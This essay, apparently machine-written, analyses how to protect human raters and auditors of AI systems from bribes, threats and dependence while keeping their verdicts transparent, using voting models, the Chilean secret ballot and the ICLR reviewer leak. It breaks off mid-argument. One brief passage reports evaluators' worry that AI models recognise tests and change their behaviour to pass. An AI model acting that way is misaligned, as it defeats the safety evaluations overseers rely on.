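# Protecting human raters and auditors of AI systems from pressure while keeping their judgements transparent

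## Who judges AI systems, who can press them, and what can be made visible

People judge AI systems at most stages of development and sale. Contract workers compare a chatbot's answers while its developer is still training it. Members of the public vote on rival chatbots on ranking websites. Around the time of a model's release, outside specialists test it or inspect the company behind it. All of these people are *evaluators*, meaning people whose judgement of an AI system or AI company others rely on. *Raters* are evaluators who score or compare a system's outputs. *Auditors* are people or bodies outside the developer who examine its systems, practices or claims and report a conclusion. The *verdict* is that conclusion alone, without the reasons for it or the name of whoever reached it.

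Verdicts affect other people's money and influence, which gives those people reason to bribe evaluators, threaten them or cut off their resources. Hiding evaluators' identities makes them harder to approach, but naming them lets anyone look for signs of a bought verdict. This conflict is much older than AI. The law professors Zamir and Engel described it in 2021 for juries, procurement officials and expert committees in *Sunlight Is the Best Disinfectant-or Is It?*. They accept that publicity generally helps keep decision-makers honest, but argue that keeping their identities secret can work better where outside pressure is the main danger.

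### The evaluators and what hangs on their verdicts

Paid raters probably do most of the judging. Some OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which relays documents and interviews from the news site 404 Media. In one of these projects, contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and score the replies, including for flattery of the user. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a gap in the company's filters affected 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

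In the usual method, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict such choices, then adjusts the chatbot until it produces answers that the second model scores highly. The raters' verdicts therefore shape the chatbot's habits. A single verdict has almost no effect. One contractor in the 404 Media interviews admitted to choosing at random, or choosing the worst answer on purpose, and was unsure how much difference it made. But a bias shared by thousands of raters can change how the chatbot behaves, and several parties might want one. The developer wants a model that pleases customers and ships on time. The labour vendor, the firm that recruits raters and sells their work, wants fast output and a contented client. A government might want answers about a disputed border to favour its claim, and a competitor would gain if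 the ratings were worthless.

Expert graders do similar work on material an ordinary rater could not assess. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes brokers such as Mercor and Surge supplying coders, lawyers and investment bankers to AI companies. dev.ua's *The "Invisible Army" of Developers* reports that Anthropic uses feedback from nearly 1,000 software engineers to improve Claude Code, its programming tool. These graders' judgements determine what the model will treat as good law or good code. Fewer people can catch their mistakes, so each grader matters more, and a developer selling to law firms or banks has a direct interest in being told that the model's answers are sound.

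Visitors to a public ranking decide which model appears to be the best. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor reads answers from two randomly drawn, anonymous models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Elo system from chess, in which the winner of each contest takes points from the loser. Buyers and investors read such rankings, so a developer gains when its model climbs and nearly as much when a rival's falls. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested how hard it would be to cheat. Only about 1% of new contests involve any given model, so waiting for the favoured model to appear is inefficient. But votes in other contests can also affect its rank, because they change the points of the models it is ranked against. In experiments on about 1.7 million past votes, a rigger who voted strategically in all contests could raise a model's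 rank with only hundreds of new votes.

Outside auditors report on the system or the company as a whole. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that third-party assessments confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards. A standards specialist explained in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that auditors' findings feed a cycle of tests and repairs that ends in a decision whether to release the model. The company makes that decision. NPR found no law requiring such audits as of late September 2026; the European Union's AI Act only recommends them. An unfavourable verdict can still delay a developer's release and cost its investors money, which a competitor would welcome. A state may want a model cleared quickly for its own use, or may want a foreign one to fail.

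How much a verdict on an AI system is worth as evidence depends on who controlled the assessment. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) grades assessments from low to high independence by whether the developer chooses which systems are examined, which questions the assessor may ask, and what the assessor may disclose. The scale runs from self-assessment to assessments in which only the assessor limits the scope of the work or the wording of the findings.

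Embedded evaluators are auditors who work inside an AI company with access to some of its internal systems and staff. The argument for them is that testing the finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may run a dangerous model internally long before release, and that much of the risk depends on the procedures around the model, including whether monitoring covers every use of it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The team has six members, with company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations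 on 16 November. An embedded evaluator's verdict affects whether outsiders can believe the company's account of its own risks, and the company has the most to gain from changing that verdict.

The AI system is itself an interested party, at least in the sense that it can behave differently when examined. Evaluators told NPR they worry about models that recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass it.

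### Bribe, threat and dependence

*Pressure* is any reward, threat or dependence that gives an evaluator a reason, other than the evidence, to change a verdict. A bribe is a reward that depends on the verdict, and it need not be cash. For example, a developer about to raise money might tell an auditor that a well-paid seat on its advisory board will be available next spring if the report finds no problems.

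A threat works the same way, with a loss in place of a gain. Zamir and Engel give the example of a defendant who promises to hurt the jurors if they convict. One of the clearer reports from AI work concerns a related matter, the treatment of people who spoke out. For *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviewed a Kenyan data worker, identified as Grace, who had worked for the outsourcing firm Sama on a contract for Meta. Grace recalled that after a Swedish newspaper revealed what the cameras in Meta's smart glasses were recording, a search began for whoever had leaked the information, with the warning "if we find you, we are going to deal with you." Sama later made more than 1,000 people redundant when Meta ended the work. Grace said that workers had heard the newspaper story was the cause, while she and several colleagues said that Meta had cited only compliance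 with Kenyan employment law. The report doesn't show that anyone changed a rating, but it does show how easily a whole workforce can come to fear the client.

Evaluators can feel pressure without any offer or warning, because they know who controls their next task, contract or login. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models, and its use of company products without paying for all the computing power, give it an incentive to maintain what NPR quotes it as calling "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Companies also control how much time evaluators get. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and received four, although under the disclosure standard it follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

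Raters' financial dependence is more acute, because their pay is low and their work can end suddenly. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a trade union, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and reports a median wage of $15 an hour; 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks. In 2025, more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products lost their jobs at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic with little or no warning, according to IANS's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors*. They included "super raters" who refined the answers of Google's chatbot. In October 2026, nearly 550 employees of the data company Innodata in India also lost their jobs abruptly, according to Business Today's *They logged in for a normal Monday*, and workers said that raters were among those dismissed in the Philippines. In both cases the explanation was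 that a project was winding down. There is no evidence that either company was punishing unwelcome ratings, but raters who have seen such layoffs know without being told that it matters to keep the client satisfied.

Someone who bribes or threatens an evaluator has to find out whether the evaluator complied. Dependence can bias a judgement without any such check and without the evaluator noticing, a difference that matters for every remedy. Zamir and Engel cite behavioural research in which people who intend to be fair still drift towards self-serving decisions.

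A direct stake in the outcome is a separate problem. An auditor who owns shares in the audited company has a reason to favour it even if nobody presses her, and Zamir and Engel conclude that anonymity makes such cases worse. The remedy is to remove her from the panel. Anthropic accordingly lists holding no equity in the audited company among its conditions for evaluators. However, Accenture, a consultancy it has also engaged as an embedded evaluator, has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to other firms.

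### Seven things that can be open or closed

Calls for transparent evaluation usually don't specify what should be made visible. There are at least seven possibilities, and an institution can publish some while withholding others.

The verdict reveals the least, since a reader told only that "the safeguards are adequate" can do little except believe it or not. The reasons show how the evaluator reached the verdict, and they can be published without the evaluator's name. Zamir and Engel, for example, propose that governments keep telling losing bidders why they lost a contract while concealing which officials made the choice.

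The method covers which version of the model the evaluator tested, which questions they used and which scoring rule they applied. In its guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI safety institute, asks evaluators to disclose a test's purpose and method, the model's settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. The guidance illustrates why this matters with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On a different set of similar questions, it might score anywhere from 74% to 89% (a 95% confidence interval). A rival's score of 87% may therefore not show that it is the better model. An evaluation body could probably disclose all the information ISED asks for without naming any of its staff.

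Judges' names and their verdicts can be made public separately. Anyone can in principle find out who votes for the Academy Awards, but nobody outside the count learns how a member voted. The committee that chooses the companies in the S&P 500 share index publishes its decisions, which move prices, but its members are anonymous. Outsiders have not known who leads it since the last known chair stepped down. *Attribution* is the information that links a verdict to the person who gave it.

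Evaluators' identities can also be disclosed after a delay. The World Health Organization did not reveal who sat on the committee that advised it on the 2009 influenza pandemic until the committee had finished its task. Zamir and Engel doubt that delay alone is enough in many cases, since an evaluator who expects to be named next year can still fear retaliation then.

The last of the seven is the audience, since information can be shared with some people and withheld from others. An American state court allowed a defendant's lawyer to see information about the jurors but forbade the lawyer to pass it to the defendant. ISED distinguishes between the general public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need the full details of a weakness to fix it.

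Withheld information can sometimes be inferred from what is disclosed. For example, where only a handful of people have the expertise to write a report, a reader may recognise an unnamed author from the reasoning.

### One audit, four regimes

Suppose a developer wants to release a model with strong biological knowledge, and five auditors must decide whether its safeguards are good enough. Okafor, Rao and Haas vote to pass it, while Lindqvist and Mendes vote to fail it. Under every disclosure regime, the public learns that the model passed and reads the panel's arguments on both sides. The regimes differ only in what people can learn about the auditors.

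| Regime | What the public sees | What the regulator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Fully named | Five names, each with its vote | The same |
| Counted but unattributed | Five names and a tally of 3–2 | The same |
| Pseudonymous | Five aliases, each with its vote and its past votes | The same |
| Named to a regulator only | A tally of 3–2 and no names | Five names, each with its vote and its past votes |

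If panel members' names are published with their votes, a journalist can discover that Haas has passed every system he examined, including two that later proved dangerous, and that Rao's brother works for the developer. Readers can then discount their votes, and a professional body can discipline them. But the developer can also see who voted which way and decline to have Lindqvist on the next panel. An angry stranger can find her address, and anyone who bought Rao's vote can confirm that he voted as agreed.

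If the panel publishes its members' names and a tally without individual votes, the journalist can still find Rao's brother, but nobody can show that Haas always votes to pass. From a 3–2 tally for passing, the developer can infer only a 2/5 probability that Lindqvist dissented, and a briber who paid Rao for a pass can be only 3/5 sure of having got it. A 4–1 tally for passing raises the briber's confidence to 4/5, and a unanimous result reveals every vote. The developer can also punish the whole panel by going elsewhere next time.

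A *pseudonym* is a stable alias that lets people follow an evaluator's record without learning who the evaluator is. Haas might appear as "Heron". The public can then see that Heron passes everything and stop trusting Heron, but it can't see conflicts of interest, such as a brother who works for the developer. A stranger who wants to threaten Heron doesn't know whom to contact. Haas, however, could prove to the developer that Heron is his alias. His public record would then serve as a *receipt*, which is evidence an evaluator can use to prove to someone else how they voted, and so collect a bribe or escape a threat. Anyone who unmasks Heron also learns all of Heron's past votes.

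When only the regulator knows the names, it can examine bank records and family ties, compare each auditor's votes over the years, and remove or prosecute a corrupt one. Everybody else has to trust it to be diligent. The developer learns nothing about individuals unless someone leaks, and the law can punish leaks. In California, for example, a court employee who knowingly discloses sealed information identifying jurors commits a misdemeanour. The weakness is that the regulator may have its own interest in the outcome. If the government wants this model released, its officials know that Lindqvist and Mendes opposed it.

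### The trade-off, stated exactly

A briber who offers Rao money for a pass has to know afterwards how Rao voted, because otherwise Rao could take the money and vote as he likes. The exception is a briber who settles for paying on the panel's overall result. Someone who threatens Lindqvist also needs to know how Lindqvist voted. A member of the public who wants to know whether Rao is honest needs to see his votes under his name across many audits, because a pattern of surprising votes is much stronger evidence than a single one. Publishing named votes therefore helps bribers check that a judge voted as agreed, as well as helping the public check the judge's honesty, and no rule can restrict a public page to readers with good intentions.

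The statement concerns only whether a judgement is attributed to the person who made it. It gives no reason to hide a test's method or the reasons for a verdict, except where these would reveal who made it. It also does not settle whether a given institution should worry more about bribed judges or about lazy and biased ones.

It also assumes that the person applying the pressure depends on published information, which is often false. A labour vendor can log what each rater chose, and reviewers check the contractors' work, so hiding raters' names from the public does not shield them from the firm that pays them. Their protection depends on what the vendor and the client can see.

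### Secrecy for the evaluator and secrecy for the company

Some confidentiality protects evaluators by hiding their names or votes from people who might reward or harm them. Other confidentiality protects the audited company by hiding what the evaluator saw or concluded, or which company ordered the work. People who defend one kind often use arguments that apply only to the other. A fair way to tell them apart is to ask who would suffer if the information came out.

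Data work is very secretive, and nearly all of the secrecy benefits the companies. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes projects identified only by a nickname, with no information about the final client, and agreements that forbid workers to discuss their tasks outside the platform. According to SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinational corporations, Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they had used. Anonymity protected the contractors who talked to 404 Media, but they would have needed it less if their terms had not barred them from speaking to the press. Grace started each night shift at Sama with a biometric check-in. Workers like her are fully visible to the firms that can dismiss them but invisible to the public, which might have checked their judgements or defended them.

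AI companies can protect their secrets by restricting what auditors publish. According to Infobae, Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators. Organisations in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, need the company's approval before they publish their findings, while those in the middle tier do not. METR, the only organisation in the top tier, has the deepest access and may publish subject to limited redactions. The approval requirement does not protect a SecureBio researcher from bribes or threats, and if anything it makes the researcher more dependent on Anthropic.

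Some secrecy protects the public or keeps tests valid, without favouring evaluators or developers. ISED advises evaluators to withhold test questions that would teach a reader to build a weapon, and to hold back part of any test set so that developers cannot train on the answers. Anthropic gives two reasons for keeping safety information private: malicious actors could use some of it, and some is commercially sensitive. Outsiders share only the first concern, and a company that may cite either reason without saying which can withhold a trade secret as if it were dangerous to publish.

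The two main kinds of secrecy came into conflict at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, when the company fired three safety researchers after looking into their contacts with an outside safety researcher. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its models' internal designs, and that its security staff found some of them had set their messages to disappear. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. The three disputed this and said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, and that OpenAI replied that there had been a "breach of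 trust". Outsiders cannot tell from this which side is right, but they can see that a policy meant to keep designs away from competitors also affects which employees will risk talking to an auditor.

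## The case for secret judgement

The usual argument for hiding who made each judgement is that anyone who bribes or threatens an evaluator needs to know whether the evaluator obeyed. If they learn this from seeing who made each judgement, hiding that should stop bribes and threats from working.

Secrecy rules out pressure only if attributing judgements to evaluators is the only way to find out whether they obeyed, and only if whoever applies the pressure needs to find out. Neither condition always holds, so the argument shows only that secrecy makes pressure harder to apply, sometimes enormously so.

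### What a briber needs to find out

Suppose a developer offers the auditor Rao a bribe *B* to vote to pass its model, and will pay if it believes he did. Let *p* be the probability that the developer believes Rao voted to pass when he did, and *q* the probability that it believes this when he voted to fail. On average, Rao earns *pB* by voting to pass and *qB* by voting to fail, so his incentive to obey is (*p* − *q*)*B*.

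If the panel publishes its votes, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so the whole bribe counts. If the developer learns nothing about individual votes, *p* equals *q*, and no sum is large enough to sway him. If the votes have a one-in-ten chance of leaking and the developer pays only if a leak proves how he voted, it must offer ten times as much to have the same effect as when votes are published. The same arithmetic applies to threats, with the harm in place of *B*, so even imperfect secrecy gives some protection.

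Rao acts on his own estimates of *p* and *q*. If he wrongly thinks the developer can see his vote, he has as much reason to obey as if it could. Evaluators therefore have to believe that their votes are secret, and many don't. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) reports that about 35% of the machine-learning researchers surveyed agreed that they feared being identified as reviewers when a conference might make their reviews public. About 45% disagreed, and senior researchers seemed about as afraid as junior ones.

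People can feel pressure over their judgements even when nobody offers them anything or checks what they decided. Zamir and Engel cite controlled studies of students who mark one another's work, in which anonymous markers inflated fewer grades and made more critical comments. The students wanted to avoid their classmates' disapproval, and anonymity helped because classmates couldn't tell whom to resent.

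### Buying five auditors for $500

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that when votes are visible, a panel can be far cheaper to bribe than a single judge, even though the briber has to win over a majority. In the paper's example, three neighbours vote on a property developer's plan for land they own together. The same kind of bribery works on a panel of five auditors.

Suppose that Okafor, Rao, Haas, Lindqvist and Mendes all think a model unsafe. If it passes, the panel's reputation will suffer, at a cost of $200,000 to each of them however they voted. Three votes are enough to pass it. The developer privately makes each auditor the same offer: $100 for a vote to pass, or $200,100 if that vote proves decisive. A vote to pass is decisive when exactly two of the other four auditors also vote to pass. Mendes faces these results:

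| Others voting to pass | If Mendes votes to fail | If Mendes votes to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Model fails; she gets $0 | Model fails; she gains $100 |
| 2 | Model fails; she gets $0 | Model passes; she loses $200,000, receives $200,100 and gains $100 |
| 3 or 4 | Model passes; she loses $200,000 | Model passes; she loses $200,000, receives $100 and is down $199,900 |

Each auditor is $100 better off voting to pass, whatever she expects the others to do. All five therefore vote to pass, so no vote is decisive and the developer never owes the large sum. It pays $500 for a verdict that costs the auditors $1 million between them, whereas an auditor deciding alone would have demanded $200,000.

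If the auditors all promise each other to vote to fail, each still gains $100 by breaking the promise, so they would need a contract with penalties. An outsider might not notice anything odd about the vote. The developer could leave Lindqvist out of the offer, let her dissent, and still win 4–1 for $400, because with four votes to pass, no single one is decisive.

The briber needs to see every vote, and the auditors need to believe it would really pay $200,100. In the version printed in 2007, Dal Bó says a key condition is that the briber can reward decisive votes differently from others. He also concedes that such intricate offers may be hard to communicate quickly and safely. Few bribers are likely to offer these exact terms, so the $500 is best read as the lowest price that visible votes make possible. Dal Bó suggests that cheap capture may help explain why American interest groups seem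 to get so much for their money. He cites data in which the benefits averaged around 10,000 times the spending, though other explanations would fit that figure too.

Now suppose the panel announces only "pass" or "fail". The developer can't tell whose vote was decisive, so it has to make payment depend on the result. To be confident of winning, it must promise three auditors slightly more than $200,000 each if the model passes. Those three now want the model to pass and will vote for it even in secret. Secrecy has raised the price of the bribes from $500 to just over $600,000, but a developer with $10 million at stake in the release would still find them worth paying.

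How much of that increase is due to secrecy depends on the offers a briber can make. Dal Bó finds that a briber who sees the votes but can only make a plain offer, a set sum for a vote to pass, must again pay just over $600,000 to be certain of the result. A briber willing to take a chance may pay much less. *Buying voters* (2024) models a committee member who accepts a plain bribe if it exceeds her loss multiplied by the probability that her vote decides the matter. If Mendes puts that probability at 5%, she will accept any bribe above $10,000. The more she expects her colleagues to give in, the smaller the bribe she will accept.

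Visible votes also let the public punish whoever voted badly, which the example has so far left out. Suppose each auditor seen to pass an unsafe model loses another $50,000 in future work. With visible votes, the developer now has to cover that loss for all five auditors, which costs about $250,000. If votes are hidden, Dal Bó assumes that the public dismisses the whole panel after a bad verdict, so three auditors each need $250,000 in compensation, or $750,000 in all. Secrecy still gives more protection, but the gap narrows as the public penalty grows, and in this example it closes at $300,000 per auditor. Above that, secrecy no longer raises the developer's cost, and it prevents the public from removing only the auditors who voted badly.

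Dal Bó advises keeping votes secret "unless the pressure stemming from individual accountability is strong and well advised". He considers pressure well advised when the audience can tell a good vote from a bad one. The public may take years to learn which vote on an AI model's safeguards was right, if it ever does.

### Adding a threat

Someone who can hurt an evaluator needs less money to bribe them. In the example with plain offers, suppose the developer also threatens each auditor with harm worth $150,000 for a vote to fail. Three votes that cost $200,000 each now cost just over $50,000 each. The developer spends nothing on the threats if everyone obeys, because nobody has to carry them out. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella modelled this combination in *Plata o Plomo?* (2006), whose title means "silver or lead", a bribe or a bullet. Threats can also harm a panel before anyone votes, by changing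 who is willing to serve. In the 2006 model, they make public office less attractive, so able people stay out of it. Zamir and Engel likewise expect that some people who fear pressure will agree to judge only if their identity stays secret.

The developer could also threaten to hurt all five auditors if the model fails. A secret ballot would not protect them, because the developer could carry out the threat without knowing how anyone voted, hurting even those who voted to pass. The panel would have to conceal who its members are.

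American courts sometimes keep jurors anonymous. Zamir and Engel list grounds that judges have accepted for doing so, including a defendant's ties to organised crime, past attempts to interfere with the court, and publicity that could expose jurors to harassment.

Keeping judges' names secret can also protect them from offers of rewards. An anonymous committee of six to ten employees of the index company chooses which companies join the S&P 500. Zamir and Engel cite a study that found a company's share price rose by more than 3% immediately after it joined the index, so companies have a reason to try to influence the committee. Zamir and Engel suggest that anonymity may explain why the index has succeeded despite light regulation. That is plausible, but they have no similar committee with named members to compare it with.

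### What changed when Chilean landlords lost sight of the vote

Evidence from elections is stronger, and it concerns voters who depended on their employers. Landlords in rural Chile employed workers on good enough terms that the workers would be worse off if they lost their jobs. The landlords could also see how these workers voted, because the parties supplied their own ballot papers. Chile introduced an effective secret ballot in 1958.

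*Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) compared election results across localities before and after the change. Before it, localities where more workers depended on landlords supported the right-wing parties, the traditional allies of the landed elite, much more strongly. After it, this difference disappeared.

Comparing places gives stronger evidence than a national swing would. If Chileans had simply moved to the left, support for the right should have fallen everywhere, leaving much of the gap between the landlords' strongholds and other places. Some other change could have affected the strongholds in the same years, and local results can't show how any individual worker voted. But the pattern is what one would expect if landlords had been directing votes and could no longer check them.

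Land prices support the same conclusion. If owning an estate gave the owner control over votes to trade for political favours, buyers should have been willing to pay for that control. *The Political Value of Land* estimates that these political gains made up 25% of the price of Chilean land before 1958. Prices fell after the reform, especially where more of the workers were *inquilinos*, tenant labourers who lived on the estates.

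The landlords could still hire and dismiss whomever they liked, but they no longer knew how each worker had voted. This is encouraging for evaluators who depend on the people they judge, provided that someone can keep their verdicts from the employer.

### What happened when reviewers' names leaked

In November 2025 AI researchers saw the opposite change, when a leak exposed the names of anonymous reviewers on OpenReview, a website that many AI conferences use to collect papers and reviews. One of these conferences, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), decided on 13,763 papers for its 2026 meeting with the help of 18,054 reviewers. Anyone can read ICLR's reviews and scores online, but labels replace the reviewers' names, so the leak linked names to reviews that were already public.

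On 27 November 2025, ICLR learned of a fault in OpenReview's software that revealed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (the researchers who weigh each paper's reviews) (ICLR, 2025). OpenReview fixed it about an hour later. In a statement quoted in Atoms' *The OpenReview / ICLR 2026 Identity Leak* (2025), OpenReview described unauthorised access to "the identities of normally anonymous roles" across conferences. It promised to email the people whose identities were exposed and to contact law enforcement agencies.

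By the time of the fix, someone had already collected the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, 45% of the conference, and the data was circulating online. The next morning the organisers found an account that had named reviewers in public comments on 600 papers.

People soon used the names. ICLR reported possible collusion between authors and reviewers, and found that people who were neither had harassed and intimidated multiple reviewers and offered them bribes. In a later retrospective, ICLR said that reviewers had felt pressured to change their scores. The fault had been exploitable for about three weeks, since the start of the period when authors answer criticism and reviewers can revise their scores. According to reports the organisers received, people may have been exploiting it since 11 November.

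The organisers froze the discussion so that a reviewer under pressure could no longer change anything, and restored every review and score to its state before the discussion began. They also gave each paper a new area chair so that nobody outside would know whom to approach. They banned the person who had spread the names and rejected papers by members of the ICLR community who had taken part in collusion, threats or harassment.

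The repair also erased three weeks of honest changes of mind, along with any dishonest ones, and the new area chairs had to work out where each discussion would have ended. ICLR says that the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptances was similar to that in earlier years, and takes this as a sign that its approach worked.

The same fault did much less damage to ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for computational linguistics conferences. Its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) reports that OpenReview analysed its server logs and found a very minor impact on the service. Nearly all the service's reviews were already final, so only a few late ones could have been influenced. A briber gains little from learning a reviewer's name after the reviewer can no longer change the score. Timing probably isn't the whole explanation, though,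 since ICLR's data was also the data that circulated.

ICLR hasn't published a count of the bribes or of the scores that changed under pressure. The leak is good evidence that some people will exploit reviewers' names within days of getting them, but much weaker evidence of how often reviewers give in. These reviewers had also expected to stay anonymous, so trials in which reviewers agree beforehand to sign their reviews are a better guide to how named reviewing works when everyone expects it.

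Keeping names secret also takes enforcement and money. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs conferences in the field, warned that anyone who used the leaked information could be banned for several years. ICML, a large AI conference, doubled its donation to OpenReview, partly to fund security audits.

### Ways round secrecy

A briber who can't see votes can still pay on the result, as the developer did for $600,000. It may be cheaper to keep opponents from voting. Suppose three auditors would fail a model and two would pass it. The developer offers two of the three opponents well-paid consulting work in the week of the vote. They accept, and the remaining members pass the model 2–1. The developer needs to know only who attended, which panels normally record, and the payment looks like ordinary business. The panel can prevent this by requiring three votes to pass,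 however many members attend, but then a competitor can make the model fail by keeping members away.

Publishing the tally also helps a briber who targets the whole panel, because a unanimous result reveals how every member voted. Dal Bó mentions schemes that pay according to the share of the vote and could win every vote for a negligible sum. They are fragile, because each voter has to know about the offers to the others and expect the others to respond to them. He thinks this makes the schemes impractical in a general election, where the briber would probably have to advertise in the mass media. On a panel of five, one message to all the members would be enough. A panel that hides individual votes is therefore safer if it also withholds the count.

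If all five auditors must agree before an AI model can pass, the developer can tell from a pass how each of them voted. But requiring unanimity also makes every vote decisive, so in Dal Bó's model the cheap trick fails, and the developer has to compensate all five auditors at a cost of $1 million. Someone who wants the AI model to fail needs to bribe only one auditor.

Secrecy is weakest when few people could have given the verdict. If there is only one auditor, publishing the verdict reveals her vote, and only her name can be hidden. Her name may also be hard to hide if she has to explain her verdict, since *ECHO* (2026) indicates that the subject matter and style of an anonymous review can help link it to its author.

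Evaluators may also choose to give up their anonymity. Zamir and Engel point out that an anonymous judge can approach the side that benefited and ask for a reward, and they cite a case in which someone bribed a supposedly anonymous juror. They expect this to be rarer when winners and losers are equally able to retaliate. For example, a member of a research grant committee can't safely reveal himself to a winner, because the losers might find out too.

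Audits of AI systems often lack that balance. The developer is a single organised company and knows what it gains from a favourable verdict, while the people an unsafe model might harm are scattered and may not know that an audit took place. An auditor who reveals himself to the developer therefore has little to fear from the people at risk. Zamir and Engel reply that most people follow confidentiality rules even when they would gain by breaking them, and that public interest groups can sometimes act for scattered people who stand to lose.

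An auditor whose name is hidden can still prove what he did by showing the developer his draft report. A secret ballot is better in this respect if it leaves the voter no way to prove how he voted, which cryptographic voting schemes are designed to guarantee.

### Whether the judged may know their judge

Even if secrecy prevented every bribe, the person being judged might have a right to know who the judge is. Courts have had to decide this where judges were in extreme danger. In the 1990s Peru and Colombia used "faceless" judges, whose identities defendants never learned, in terrorism cases, and Colombia also used them in drug trafficking cases. Insurgents and traffickers had murdered judges, and both governments said the practice was necessary for safety.

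In *Castillo Petruzzi v. Peru* (1999), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Peru had violated four Chileans' right to a competent, independent and impartial tribunal. A faceless military court had convicted them of treason, and because they didn't know who their judges were, they couldn't assess whether the judges were fit to try them. The Inter-American Court also objected to the military trying civilians, so its ruling didn't rest on anonymity alone.

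The threat to the judges was real and is a strong reason to keep their names from defendants, but it is a much weaker reason to deny defendants any way to challenge a judge who has a personal interest in the case.

American law on anonymous juries takes more account of that difference. Zamir and Engel report that most jurisdictions allow such juries in the right circumstances and don't think they violate the defendant's constitutional rights. They commend Minnesota's rule, under which a court must hold a hearing, find strong reason to believe that the jurors need protection, explain its findings in writing and limit any disadvantage to the parties. Some state courts remain wary, because jurors who are told to stay anonymous may conclude that the defendant is dangerous. One proposal is to make every jury anonymous, so that jurors have no reason to infer anything about the defendant from their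 anonymity.

An AI developer has a weaker claim to know who is judging it than someone facing prison does. Zamir and Engel think a right to know who decides is least likely to exist in private dealings, where people can usually refuse to deal with anonymous decision-makers. A developer that commissions a voluntary audit is in roughly that position. If a law made the audit a condition of selling the model, the developer could no longer refuse, and its claim would be stronger. Either way, it has a legitimate interest in knowing whether the auditor owns shares in a competitor. An independent body could check this, and hear the developer's objections, without revealing the auditor's name.

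## The case for named judgement

Hiding who made each judgement protects an honest evaluator from bribes and threats, but it also protects a lazy or partial one from everybody else. If the public can't tell that Haas passes every model he examines, nobody has a reason to stop hiring him. The argument for naming evaluators has three premises:

1. Evaluators have biases, and some of them don't work hard enough.
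2. If people can see who gave a verdict, a bad verdict costs the person who gave it.
3. An evaluator who faces that cost takes more care and resists bias.

If all three hold, naming evaluators should improve their verdicts. Hardly anyone disputes the first. The second relies on unstated assumptions, because a bad verdict hurts its author only if the audience can recognise it as bad and wants a good one. An audience that can't judge accuracy will judge something else, such as how expert the verdict sounds, and one that wants a particular answer may punish accuracy.

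Zamir and Engel favour anonymity in some settings, but they collect a fair amount of evidence for the third premise. In one experiment, mock jurors who expected to justify their decisions remembered the case better than others did, and the order of the evidence swayed them less. In another, anonymous mock juries chose the harshest available punishment significantly more often than identifiable juries did. Transparency also reduces laziness in the theoretical model in *Information acquisition and transparency in committees* (2012). Committee members put more effort into learning before they decide, which makes correct decisions more likely.

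The first of those experiments varied whether jurors had to give reasons, though, and an unnamed auditor can give reasons to a regulator, so it supports written explanations at least as much as names. The benefit also depends on the audience. Zamir and Engel quote a review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful thought when the audience's views are unknown and the audience cares about accuracy, cares more about the process than the outcome, is reasonably well informed, and has a legitimate reason to ask. An AI developer reading an audit of its own model fails at least two of these conditions, because its views are known and it cares at least as much about the outcome as the process. The general public is often not well informed enough.

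Accountability can also push people towards whatever is easiest to defend. In a further experiment, participants divided money among students with different levels of need. Those who had to answer for their choices wasted more of it, for example by giving every student an equal share. Accountable people are also less willing to admit that their first judgement was wrong. An auditor who publicly passed one version of a model would then have a reason to pass the next.

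### Experts who want to look able

An audience can make an expert's verdicts worse by watching them, even if it wants only accuracy and always learns the truth in the end. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) shows how this happens using a model in which the expert cares only about seeming able, because a good reputation brings future work. He separates the expert's action from its consequence, which here are the verdict and whether it proved right.

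In a version of his numerical example applied to audits, half of all auditors are able, half of all models have a hidden flaw, and no auditor knows whether she is able. An able auditor always finds a warning sign in a flawed model, and finds a false one in a sound model half the time. A poor auditor finds a warning sign half the time, whether or not the model is flawed. Some time after the verdict, the public learns whether the model was flawed.

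If every auditor reported honestly, the public could work out the probability that a given auditor was able:

| Auditor's verdict | Model proves flawed | Model proves sound |
|---|---|---|
| "Flawed" | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| "Sound" | 0 | 1/2 |

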